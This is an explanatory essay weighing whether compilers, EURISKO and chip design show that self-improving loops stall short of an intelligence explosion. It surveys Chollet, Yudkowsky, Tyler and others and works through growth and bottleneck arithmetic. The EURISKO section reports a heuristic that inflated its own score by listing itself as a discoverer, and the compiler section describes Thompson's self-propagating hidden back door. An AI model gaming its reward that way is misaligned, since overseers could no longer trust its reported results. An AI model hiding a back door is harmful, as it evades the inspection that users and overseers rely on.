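# Does civilization's long record of self-improvement count against an intelligence explosion?

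## The argument and the terms needed to test it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

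People have been using tools to build better tools for a very long time, though. Programmers use compilers to compile compilers, engineers design chips on computers, machinists make lathes with lathes, and scientists work with instruments that earlier science made possible. Each of these is a feedback loop, meaning a process whose output raises its own later rate of output, and none of them ran away. Skeptics of Good's idea treat this history as evidence about AI. Their argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

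1. Civilization is already a self-improving system, because people use its tools and knowledge to make better tools and knowledge.
2. Civilization has been improving itself for a very long time and has not exploded.
3. AI is one more tool inside that system.
4. So AI should not make the system explode.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. Its strength depends on how closely AI resembles the older tools and on what "exploded" means in the second premise. The people who make the argument disagree about both.

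### Four versions

The philosopher Magnus Vinding gives the plainest defense of the third premise. The newest tools have always joined the older ones in building the next, argues Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, so machines that build machines would continue an old pattern. Vinding suspects that believers in an explosion take human software engineers to be the main bottleneck, the slowest necessary input, which limits the whole however fast the rest becomes. Suppose they are right, and a million times as many agents suddenly start writing software. Those agents would soon be waiting for hardware and energy, and the question would become whether the whole economy can explode. Here Vinding is careful. The growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, and Vinding says only that recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again. That is a real concession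 on the second premise. (Vinding also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, whose example of a self-improving system is the chipmaker Intel. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in a similar way from the smooth curve of economic output.)

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a stronger claim in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet holds that human problem-solving ability sits mostly in shared, external tools such as books, computers and institutions. Better artificial brains would join a process of self-improvement that is already under way. Chollet argues that this process makes roughly linear progress, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet describes a device that senses its own acceleration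 and fires its engine in proportion. If dropped, it would not reach infinite speed, because air friction would hold it back. Without air, something else would limit it, perhaps the speed of light. Chollet presents this as a reason to question the usual story and says it is "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes itself or its successor better at making further improvements, takes place in civilization as a whole and not in individuals. Choe Lab's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021) quotes a passage from his 2021 New Yorker essay that gives double-entry bookkeeping and the Cartesian coordinate system as examples. People who have these cognitive tools can invent more powerful ones, even though people are no more intelligent than they used to be. Chiang concludes, as Olsen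 reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. Proponents can accept Chiang's history and draw the opposite lesson. They say improvement may have stayed slow because the people making it never became more intelligent.

Tim Tyler, a programmer and essayist, starts from the same first premise but reaches a different conclusion. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that the condition for an explosion is an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, rather than Good's ultraintelligent machine. On this view, people and machines together already form such a system, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Tyler expects people to withdraw from the process slowly, checking the work of machine programmers less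 often as they come to trust it. In a talk from around 2011, Tyler expects no sudden jump when the last people drop out, but still thinks "extremely rapid progress" is likely.

Tyler and Chollet both expect AI to join a process that is long under way, but Chollet says there is no explosion and Tyler says we are already in one. Some of this difference is only vocabulary. In a video synopsis of the essay, Tyler takes "explosion" to mean exponential growth from a chain reaction, which would include an economy that grows by a steady 3% a year. A stricter definition is more useful for judging the second premise. Growth is an explosion if the loop keeps raising its percentage rate through several doublings, so steady exponential growth does not qualify.

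The rest of the difference is substantive. Tyler's essay quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion, whereas the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Those figures imply that growth has become roughly ten million times faster. The comparison is loose, because the size of a nervous system and the speed of a processor are different quantities. Still, anyone who accepts it has a precedent for enormous accelerations, which supports Good's side.

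### What counts as self-improvement

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers Chollet passage by passage. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and published the reply. The dispute depends on how "self-improving system" is defined. Chollet had written that nobody needs to speculate about such systems because they are everywhere. His examples included better manufacturing robots that make better manufacturing robots, empires that gain more military means to expand as they grow, and investors who can make more money when they have more of it.

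Yudkowsky grants all of this if "self-improving" covers any process that contains at least one positive feedback loop. On that definition a savings account is self-improving, and so is a fission bomb, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split other nuclei. The steps in the bomb follow one another far faster than a human neuron fires. Feedback loops differ so much in speed that we can't predict how a process will behave just from knowing that it contains one.

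The narrower definition of recursive self-improvement also excludes some of Chollet's examples. A growing fortune does not make an investor better at investing, and an empire can conquer a province without learning to fight better. Science is a much better example because discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, which speed up further discovery. Chollet relies on this example in the interview.

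Yudkowsky calls the wider mistake "precedented, therefore harmless". *Harmless supernova fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2017) groups it with other bad arguments, each of which would prove that even an exploding star is safe. In the version in LessWrong's *Harmless supernova*, someone argues that hydrogen bombs already produce "super" amounts of heat by fusing light elements, and that because society has kept those bombs away from terrorists, it can manage supernovas too. The similarity between the bomb and the star does not mean that the methods that control one will control the other.

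A related fallacy is to assume that something is harmless because it is bounded. A supernova's heat is finite, but a flame-retardant suit would not protect someone from it. This fallacy bears on Chollet's falling device because friction gives the device a top speed, but that speed could still be high.

A skeptic can fairly reply that naming the fallacy does not show that AI differs from compilers as a supernova differs from a bomb. Everyone who reasons from experience relies on precedent, and someone who expects a new case to break the pattern should say which feature of it will do so. Chollet also goes beyond resemblance by proposing a mechanism, the new bottleneck that appears after every improvement, which could apply to AI as well as to anything else. Even the fission bomb example gives the skeptic some support. Neutrons also split nuclei in a lump of natural uranium, but it does not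 explode because too few of them go on to cause another fission. Yudkowsky's objection therefore defeats the bare argument that AI is safe because other loops were. It weakens much less an argument that identifies what held those loops back and gives a reason to expect the same of AI.

The two also disagreed about the facts. Chollet wrote that recursively improving systems tend to show linear or S-shaped progress, and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science and blamed human bureaucracy for it, but he thought a graph of world economic output (GDP) refuted it as a general rule. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results. For example, computer simulations help physicists,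 and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself goes up. Here are three quantities that all start at 100:

| Period | Linear: 10 more each time | Exponential: 10% more each time | Faster than exponential: 10% more, then 20%, then 30% and so on |
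|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 |

The three columns are identical after one period, and the linear and exponential columns are still hard to tell apart after three, so a short record is weak evidence about the kind of growth. By the tenth period, the last column has doubled six times and its growth rate is still rising. If a feedback loop caused that rise, the growth was an explosion in the strict sense.

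The table also shows that the GDP graph only partly helps Yudkowsky. Exponential growth in output refutes the claim that every self-improving system makes linear progress. But steady exponential growth is not an explosion, so a skeptic can drop "linear" and keep the second premise, at least for periods when the growth rate held steady.

Some of the disagreement may come from how progress is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord uses chess programs as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which works through the mathematics of these loops. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Chollet had in mind the significance of discoveries and Yudkowsky the value of goods and services, and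 neither choice is obviously wrong. Anyone judging a particular loop therefore has to say which measure they are using.

Economists often describe these possibilities with one equation. If A is the capability of a system, its rate of improvement is

dA/dt = c × A^p

where c is a constant and p measures how strongly present capability feeds further progress. With p = 0 capability has no effect on the pace, and growth is linear. With p = ½ it is quadratic, which is faster than linear and slower than exponential, and p = 1 gives exponential growth. For any p above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, at least on paper. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would step in first. The model could still fit well over a large range before that happened.

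Good's "unquestionably" looks too strong, because a machine could keep improving itself forever without an explosion. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Each improvement helps with the next, but by less and less, so after time T the machine's intelligence has grown in proportion to T log T, which is barely more than linear. The post's author finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does, though nobody has settled that question.

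### Gain and cycle time

A chain reaction is a simpler way to picture how strongly a loop feeds itself. Suppose 100 nuclei split, and each fission causes on average k further fissions. With k = 0.5, the next rounds have 50 fissions, then 25, then 12 or 13, and the reaction dies out after a total of about 200. With k = 0.9, it also dies out, but only after about 1,000. With k = 1, every round has 100 fissions for as long as the fuel lasts. With k = 2, the tenth round after the start has 102,400.

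The gain of an improvement loop is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about. If a new tool makes engineers 10% more productive, and they use the extra productivity to find another 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on, the loop has a gain of 0.5. The total improvement levels off at about 20%, twice the original. A civilization could have many useful loops like this and never come near an explosion. A loop can also begin with a gain above one and fall below it as the easy improvements run out.

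The speed of growth also depends on the cycle time, which is the time from one improvement to the next improvement it makes possible. At a gain of 2, improvements are 1,024 times as large after ten cycles, which take ten days if each cycle lasts a day and ten years if each lasts a year. If the gain and the cycle time both stay fixed, growth is exponential. For the growth rate to keep climbing, the gain has to rise or the cycles have to get shorter.

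A loop can be very dangerous without exploding in the strict sense. Neutrons in a bomb can multiply at a steady exponential rate and still destroy a city, because the cycles are so short. Ord similarly argues that if AI only made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

Ord describes a toy model, proposed by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which the cycles do shrink. The researchers in this model are programs, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

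The weak point is that cycle times would have to fall to zero. Ord shows that if they have a minimum above zero, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvement in each cycle. Such a minimum seems likely. An AI system might rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Growth could still be faster than exponential while the cycles were getting shorter. Once they reached their minimum, a constant percentage improvement per cycle would produce steady exponential growth.

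### Bottlenecks

The cost of leaving one step slow can be worked out with a rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Take a ten-hour job and make nine hours of it instant. One hour remains, so the whole job is only ten times faster, and no further improvement to the nine hours will help. In general, if a share f of the job becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

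1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making 90% of the job ten times faster, for instance, speeds up the whole by a factor of only 5.3.

The same arithmetic applies to people. The human share of a loop is the part of the work that people still have to do. If that share is 10% and people work no faster than before, the loop can run at most ten times as fast, even if machines do the rest instantly. A share of 1% allows a factor of 100, and 0.1% allows 1,000. At full automation, where no step needs a person, this limit disappears and the next slowest input sets the limit instead. Much of the dispute over whether removing people changes the growth concerns the last small share of human work.

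Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist but disputes how much they limit progress. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster. He puts the gain from computers 1,000 times faster, with the researchers unchanged, at a factor of 5 at most. By Amdahl's formula, a factor of 50 means that faster thinking speeds up about 98% of the work. If the other factor is close to 5, faster computers speed up about 80%. These shares cannot both be right for a fixed job made of separate steps, because they add up to far more than 100%.

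Yudkowsky and Chollet can both be roughly right if the steps in the job change. Amdahl's law takes those steps as given, which is its main weakness as a guide to the future. Yudkowsky expects the sped-up researchers to choose smaller experiments that need less computing. People facing a bottleneck look for ways around it, and he credits the long growth of the world economy to how often they succeed. Chollet would reply that another bottleneck always turns up. Workarounds and new bottlenecks have both appeared many times, and arithmetic alone cannot show which will come next.

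Amdahl's law also describes a single change in speed. If a loop becomes ten times faster and then stays at that pace, its growth rate jumps once but does not keep rising.

### Four questions for each case

Each historical loop can be examined with the same four questions.

1. What improved? The answer should name a measure, since progress on one scale can look flat or explosive on another.
2. Did the improver improve? The improver is whatever does the improving in a loop: a mind, a team, a program or a machine. A compiler can produce faster programs without making anyone better at writing compilers.
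3. What was the bottleneck? If people found a way round it, what took its place?
4. How large was the human share? A loop that stayed slow while people did most of the work is weaker evidence about full automation than one that stayed slow when they did almost none.

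## Compilers that compile themselves, and a program that rewrote its own rules

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into the machine instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. Suppose a program multiplies each of a million numbers by a + b. Code from a plain translation would compute a + b a million times, while code from an optimizing compiler would compute it once and reuse the result. The optimized program must still produce the same output.

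Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself. An optimizing compiler can make itself faster this way. In practice, only the first round is useful, so the process doesn't lead to an explosion, even though each faster version could compile the next without human help.

### Bootstrapping

A compiler written in the language it compiles needs an older compiler to translate it the first time, and programmers call this process bootstrapping. The older compiler might lack the a + b trick even though the new one's source code contains it.

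1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, stage 1, applies the trick to any program it compiles. But its own instructions came from the old compiler, so it runs slowly.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code. The result, stage 2, applies the trick and also benefits from it.
3. Stage 2 translates the same source code once more. The result, stage 3, is identical to stage 2.

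The third step gains nothing because the stage 1 and stage 2 compilers differ only in speed. They follow the same logic, so they produce the same output.

GCC, a widely used free compiler, goes through these three stages by default. The last two should match, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, because the compiler should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". GCC's installation guide describes a mismatch as a potentially serious bug that users should investigate and report. Any lasting self-improvement would need further change in the third round, but GCC's engineers treat such change as a sign that something has broken.

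GCC also offers a build that first makes a special copy of the compiler to count how often each part of its code runs, then uses those counts to arrange the code better in the final version. In experiments with version 3.3, this made GCC about 7% faster at compiling C programs. Another round would collect nearly the same counts, so it would gain little more.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compares the self-optimizing compiler to a person who buys a single bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. It would compound only if they kept putting the interest into new bonds.

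Ted Chiang also used bootstrapped compilers as an analogy in the 2021 New Yorker essay. They suit his view that civilization does the improving, because a compiler's new techniques come from the people who write it. A reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, accepts the analogy but holds that Chiang misread part of it. It points to a trick associated with the computer scientist Ken Thompson, in which a compiler secretly inserts a back door into programs, including every new copy of itself, while its source code shows no sign of it. GCC's comparison would not detect such a back door, since stages 2 and 3 would both contain it. The trick is a good reason to worry about what passes unseen from one generation of software to the next, but it does not make the compiler better at optimizing.

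A more relevant argument in the reply is that an iterative process will go a very long way if it reliably produces a slightly better result each time. Whether that is true depends on whether the improvements get smaller.

### A compiler that runs out of time

Yudkowsky noticed in 2008 that the argument from identical output has a gap. A compiler might have more possible optimizations than it has time to try, and apply whatever it has found when time runs out. A faster copy would search further in the same time, so its output would differ from the previous copy's, and the loop could continue.

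Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. The new copy gets 20% more searching done, and if more searching brings proportionally more speed, it finds improvements worth 24% instead of 20%. The next copy reaches 24.8%, and the one after that 24.96%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added:

20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 25%

This is a geometric series with a gain, k, of 0.2. If the original speed is 1, the limit is 1 / (1 − k), or 1.25. The compiler never becomes more than 25% faster, even though every round improves it and the rounds never end. So reliable small improvements don't produce unlimited growth if each one is a fixed fraction of the last.

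With a larger k the same rule gives very different results. This table shows the compiler's speed if every round gets the same amount of time:

| Round | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.248 | 4 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 11 | 2,047 |

At k = 1 the compiler gains the same amount every round, so its growth is linear. At k = 2 it soon roughly doubles each round, which is exponential growth but not an explosion in the strict sense.

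No real optimizer could stay at k = 2 for long, because it has to preserve the program's output, and for any given machine and set of inputs, some program produces that output fastest. Yudkowsky also called the proportional returns unrealistic. The easiest optimizations tend to be found first, which would put the true ceiling below 25%.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky claimed more broadly that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or take off when turned on itself, and is very unlikely to progress at a human pace. The table shows why someone might think so, since k = 1 is the only value between the two. But a loop with k = 1.03 and one round a year would eventually grow by about 3% a year, about as fast as a healthy economy.

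### How much compilers have improved

Compilers keep getting better because people keep thinking of new optimizations. The best-known estimate of the pace is Proebsting's law, which the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed in 1998. It holds that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. The name is partly a joke about Moore's law, which has hardware performance doubling about every 18 months. Proebsting assumed that optimization makes programs about four times faster, which is two doublings, and that the research had taken about 36 years.

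Kevin Scott of the University of Virginia tested the first assumption in *On Proebsting's Law* (2001). He compiled two standard sets of test programs with optimization turned off and compared their speed with the best results the computer's manufacturer had reported. Ordinary programs, which mostly do integer arithmetic, ran on average 3.3 times faster with optimization. Scientific programs, which do a lot of arithmetic with decimals, ran on average 8.1 times faster, with a range from 3.5 to 17.3. Scott dates the start of optimization research to 1955, so ordinary programs gained just under 3% a year and scientific programs just under 5%, while hardware improved by about 60% a year.

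Scott points out that the compiler still did some clever work with optimization turned off, so using that setting to stand in for a 1955 compiler makes the progress look smaller than it was. For the scientific programs, another bias could go the other way. The slow versions came from the free GNU Fortran compiler and the fast ones from the manufacturer's reports, so some of the 8.1 may be a difference between products.

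*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, tested a real old compiler. Its author compiled a library for processing 3D models with the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, another widely used free compiler. Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of about 50% over that time. The actual speedup was mostly 10–20%, and a few of the algorithms became slightly slower. The author suggested changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing, but warned that the test was an evening's work on a library that experts had already tuned by hand.

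The post also reports compile times, which matter more for a compiler that compiles itself. With optimization on, the 2020 version took 2.2 times as long as the 2010 version to do the same job. A gain of 10–20% from its own optimizations would fall far short of offsetting that slowdown.

A newer study, *Performance Regression in LLVM*, compares versions 8 to 20 of LLVM's C compiler, clang, on eight standard test programs. At a common optimization setting, version 20 produced code that ran between 0% and 47% faster than version 8's, or about 11% on average. The researchers then used clang itself as the test program. The median time fell by less than 2%, from 479.9 seconds with version 8 to 471.6 seconds with version 20, though their description leaves some doubt about which step they timed.

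Large jumps still happen. When ServeTheHome tested LLVM 22 against LLVM 20 in *The Case for Compilers*, one security program ran 129% faster on an NVIDIA processor. A different program ran 3.1% slower on an AMD one, and ServeTheHome calls the gains "extremely benchmark-specific". Doubling the speed of encryption does little to speed up a compiler, which spends its time on other things.

These figures probably understate what compilers have contributed. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) mentions that some optimizations later move into hardware, and chip designers get the credit. Proebsting thought researchers should work on programmers' productivity instead, which none of these tests measures. Writing a compiler in a convenient language rather than machine code saves a programmer a great deal of effort, some of which can go into the next compiler.

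That second loop runs through people, and it has kept going for about seventy years. Rebuilding the compiler takes almost no human work, but it stops helping after one round until somebody adds a new optimization to the source code. The compiler case therefore counts against the idea that improvement accelerates once people are out of the loop, because the new ideas that kept compilers improving came from people.

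### EURISKO

Unlike a compiler, some programs can change their own logic. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, spent about six years working on one and described it in *EURISKO* (1983).

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program from 1976 that looked for new mathematical concepts by altering small pieces of code. Ken Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's early results seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed. AM worked with heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalize it", but it could not invent new ones for the new fields it uncovered. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could edit another, or itself.

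In an example Lenat gives, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so a second heuristic led the program to generalize it. The program did this by replacing an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". It considered the new version much more often than the original but found it useful no more often, so it deleted the new version. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one that ruled out replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions.

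EURISKO's most famous success was in a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so there were far too many combinations to try one by one. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program simulated battles between variants of the fleet, compared winners with losers, and turned the differences into design rules.

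The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5 of the opponent's 20. A few exchanges later it had 46 left and the opponent had one. EURISKO won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fast, unarmored fleet.

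Lenat reported that after every twelve hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, threw out heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program about 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He also wrote that the program had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

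EURISKO's attempts to change its own workings went less well. One new heuristic, H59, quickly earned almost the highest possible score because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Lenat had to put some code where the heuristics could not alter it. Another new heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, and luckily it was one of the first to be deleted. Lenat had also let EURISKO edit its main control code, but its edits always caused bugs.

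### Why EURISKO ran out of steam

EURISKO's list of things to try in Traveller grew shorter over time, until the program merged what was left into its general list for games. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat concluded that AM worked because it stored its ideas in LISP, a programming language that can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two. A small random change to a short definition often gives another meaningful one. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew to half a page, and most changes then produced nonsense. The problem was worse for heuristics, because some took up more than a page from the start.

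To get EURISKO working, Lenat and his colleagues broke each heuristic into many small labeled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high percentage of changes were useful again. But a new subject needs new labels, or its definitions will grow long too. On average, EURISKO had to add one new kind of label for every seven heuristics it found. The 1983 paper presents this as a success and uses the theory mainly to explain why AM and the early versions of EURISKO had failed. The same theory predicts that EURISKO would also stall if it ran short of good labels.

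Yudkowsky argues that EURISKO lacked "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes were either blind or followed simple rules, and they did not lead to enough further changes, so k was below one. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he returns to the bond analogy and says EURISKO did reinvest, but at an interest rate too low for it ever to buy many more bonds.

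Lenat's account is more useful because the factor he names can be measured, and the measurements moved in the right direction when the pieces of code got shorter. Yudkowsky's "insight" could be a name for whatever was missing. The two accounts are compatible, though. Lenat's team did much of the work of finding a better way to write heuristics, over several years, which is a good example of what Yudkowsky meant.

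John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), a study of the history of such programs, gives a reason to doubt that insight is strictly necessary. Some AI researchers call it a "bootstrap fallacy" to think that a learning program could improve itself without limit. Hall agrees that every attempt had stalled by 2007, and that AM and EURISKO came closest. But evolution also searches blindly and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Hall concludes that evolution must somehow keep the search manageable as its products become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy how it does this. Evolution shows that a search without insight can keep going, but it took billions of years, so it isn't evidence that such a search can be fast.

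The evidence about EURISKO is weaker than its fame suggests. The tournament victories were public, but the account of what the program did by itself comes mainly from Lenat. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reports no known case of anyone reproducing the results, or even seriously trying to.

If Lenat's account is right, EURISKO is stronger evidence than the compiler against the view that removing people is enough to start an intelligence explosion. It could change its own rules and had an expert weeding out its mistakes every day, yet it still stalled. Without Lenat, it would have stalled sooner. It is weak evidence about programs that, unlike EURISKO, can rewrite a page of code and usually leave it working. AI systems that rewrite code used in their own training don't face the obstacle Lenat described, though they may well face others.

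## Computers that design computer chips

Compiling a compiler with itself helps only once, but computer chips kept improving for half a century, and engineers designed each generation on computers that used earlier chips. The Princeton CITP blog treats this as the best historical analogy for an intelligence explosion. By its estimate, computing power grew exponentially, by about 60% a year or roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, without an explosion.

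Those figures concern computing power, whereas Moore's law originally described the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. That number has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s.

### How chips help make chips

The loop has six steps:

1. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a special language such as Verilog.
2. Software translates the description into a network of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.
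3. Software decides where each gate goes and how to wire the gates together.
4. Software simulates the chip, looks for logical errors and signals that arrive too late, and checks that the factory can print every shape.
5. The designers send the finished layout to a factory, a step they call tape-out. The factory makes masks, which work like stencils for light, and prints the chips on wafers of silicon.
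6. Some of the new chips go into computers that run the same software for the next design.

In the early 1970s, people did most of this by hand. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Draftsmen drew its layout on large sheets, cut the shapes out of red plastic film and looked for mistakes by eye. Over the next two decades, engineers moved this work to electronic design automation (EDA), software that lays out, simulates and checks chips. The largest chips now have more than 200 billion transistors, which would take a person over 6,000 years to place at one per second.

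Today nobody could do the third and fourth steps without a computer. People still choose the overall design, write or review much of the description, and decide what to test.

Some of these problems are too hard even for computers to solve exactly. One is macro placement, the positioning of a chip's large blocks, such as its memory. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) describes it as NP-hard, so no known method finds the best arrangement quickly in every case, and engineers use software that finds a good one instead. Testing is even harder, because a circuit with 128 input wires has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to try. With a computer twice as fast, engineers can test every input of a circuit with only one more wire in the same time. Exponential growth in computing power can therefore bring little progress on problems like these.

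### The argument over Intel's computers

Tim Tyler holds that Moore's law is already a self-improving loop, because chip engineers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to test how strong that loop is. He asked how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn anything from how they were built.

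Yudkowsky took 18 months as the normal doubling time and described two extreme answers:

| | With 1998 computers | With sealed 2018 computers | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loop | Intel adds only as many transistors a year as it did in 1998 | Doublings take about 1.8 months until chips catch up with 2018 | Better chips are the main cause of the exponential growth |
| Weak loop | Doublings take about 19 months | Doublings take about 17 months | The growth has some other main cause, such as larger research budgets |

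He expected something close to the second row. He guessed that Intel's engineers had plenty of computers and that the company spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers. He said he did not work at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

Tyler replied that the test was too narrow. He agreed that Intel's chips have only a small direct effect inside Intel, but said they also help the people who write its design software, make its other equipment and put useful information on the internet. Taking new computers away from Intel alone would leave most of that help in place, so a fairer test would take them away from everyone.

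A commenter named Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, thought Yudkowsky was wrong about Intel. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal paths allow, and engineers find those paths with physical simulations. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. In his experience, design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, and designing them used up the extra computing power.

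Jed was much less sure about manufacturing. Smaller transistors require physical experiments, many of which would take just as long, so he conservatively assumed that better computers would not help there at all. Because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, his assumption implies that future computers would give Intel many more designs, and probably stranger ones, but would not speed up Moore's law in its original sense. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how heavily Intel depended on physics simulations.

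So the two sides were partly discussing different measures. Jed's evidence is good reason to think the loop was strong in design. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's guess of 17 to 19 months for transistor counts, but one engineer's recollections and a deliberately cautious assumption aren't enough to establish that guess.

The disagreement affects what each side expects when machines take over the research. In *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Tyler quotes a calculation that Yudkowsky himself calls naive. The calculation applies Solomonoff's shrinking series to computer chips. It assumes that human researchers working at a constant speed take 18 months for the first doubling, so the series ends after 36 months. Tyler objects that the researchers behind Moore's law did not work at a constant speed. Their genes stayed the same, but their education, software and machines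 kept improving, and the historical trend already includes that improvement.

The objection is right that if computers already do much of the work, making the people faster adds less than the naive series suggests. But faster chips did not speed up the human part of the work, and they would if the researchers were programs. How much difference this would make depends on the human share of the work, which neither Tyler nor Yudkowsky measured.

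The trend line can't supply the answer, because very different histories would produce the same line:

- Computers do not help engineers, and each doubling is as hard as the last.
- Computers make engineers ten times as productive every decade, and doublings become ten times as hard.
- Computers do not help, doublings become ten times as hard every decade, and companies put in ten times as much effort.

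All three give a steady exponential. Telling them apart requires looking at the inputs to the research as well as its outputs.

### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues explain the measurement in an earlier version of the paper (2017). They added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world, including spending on laboratory equipment and computers. They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men in the United States, so "researchers" means the number of such people the money could have hired. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the density of chips grew steadily at about 35%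 a year.

Research productivity is the percentage growth in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Growth stayed the same while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years.

The exact factor depends on whose spending counts. Weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives a factor of 8. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some early research, which would make the rise look too large, but a factor of 8 is still a big decline.

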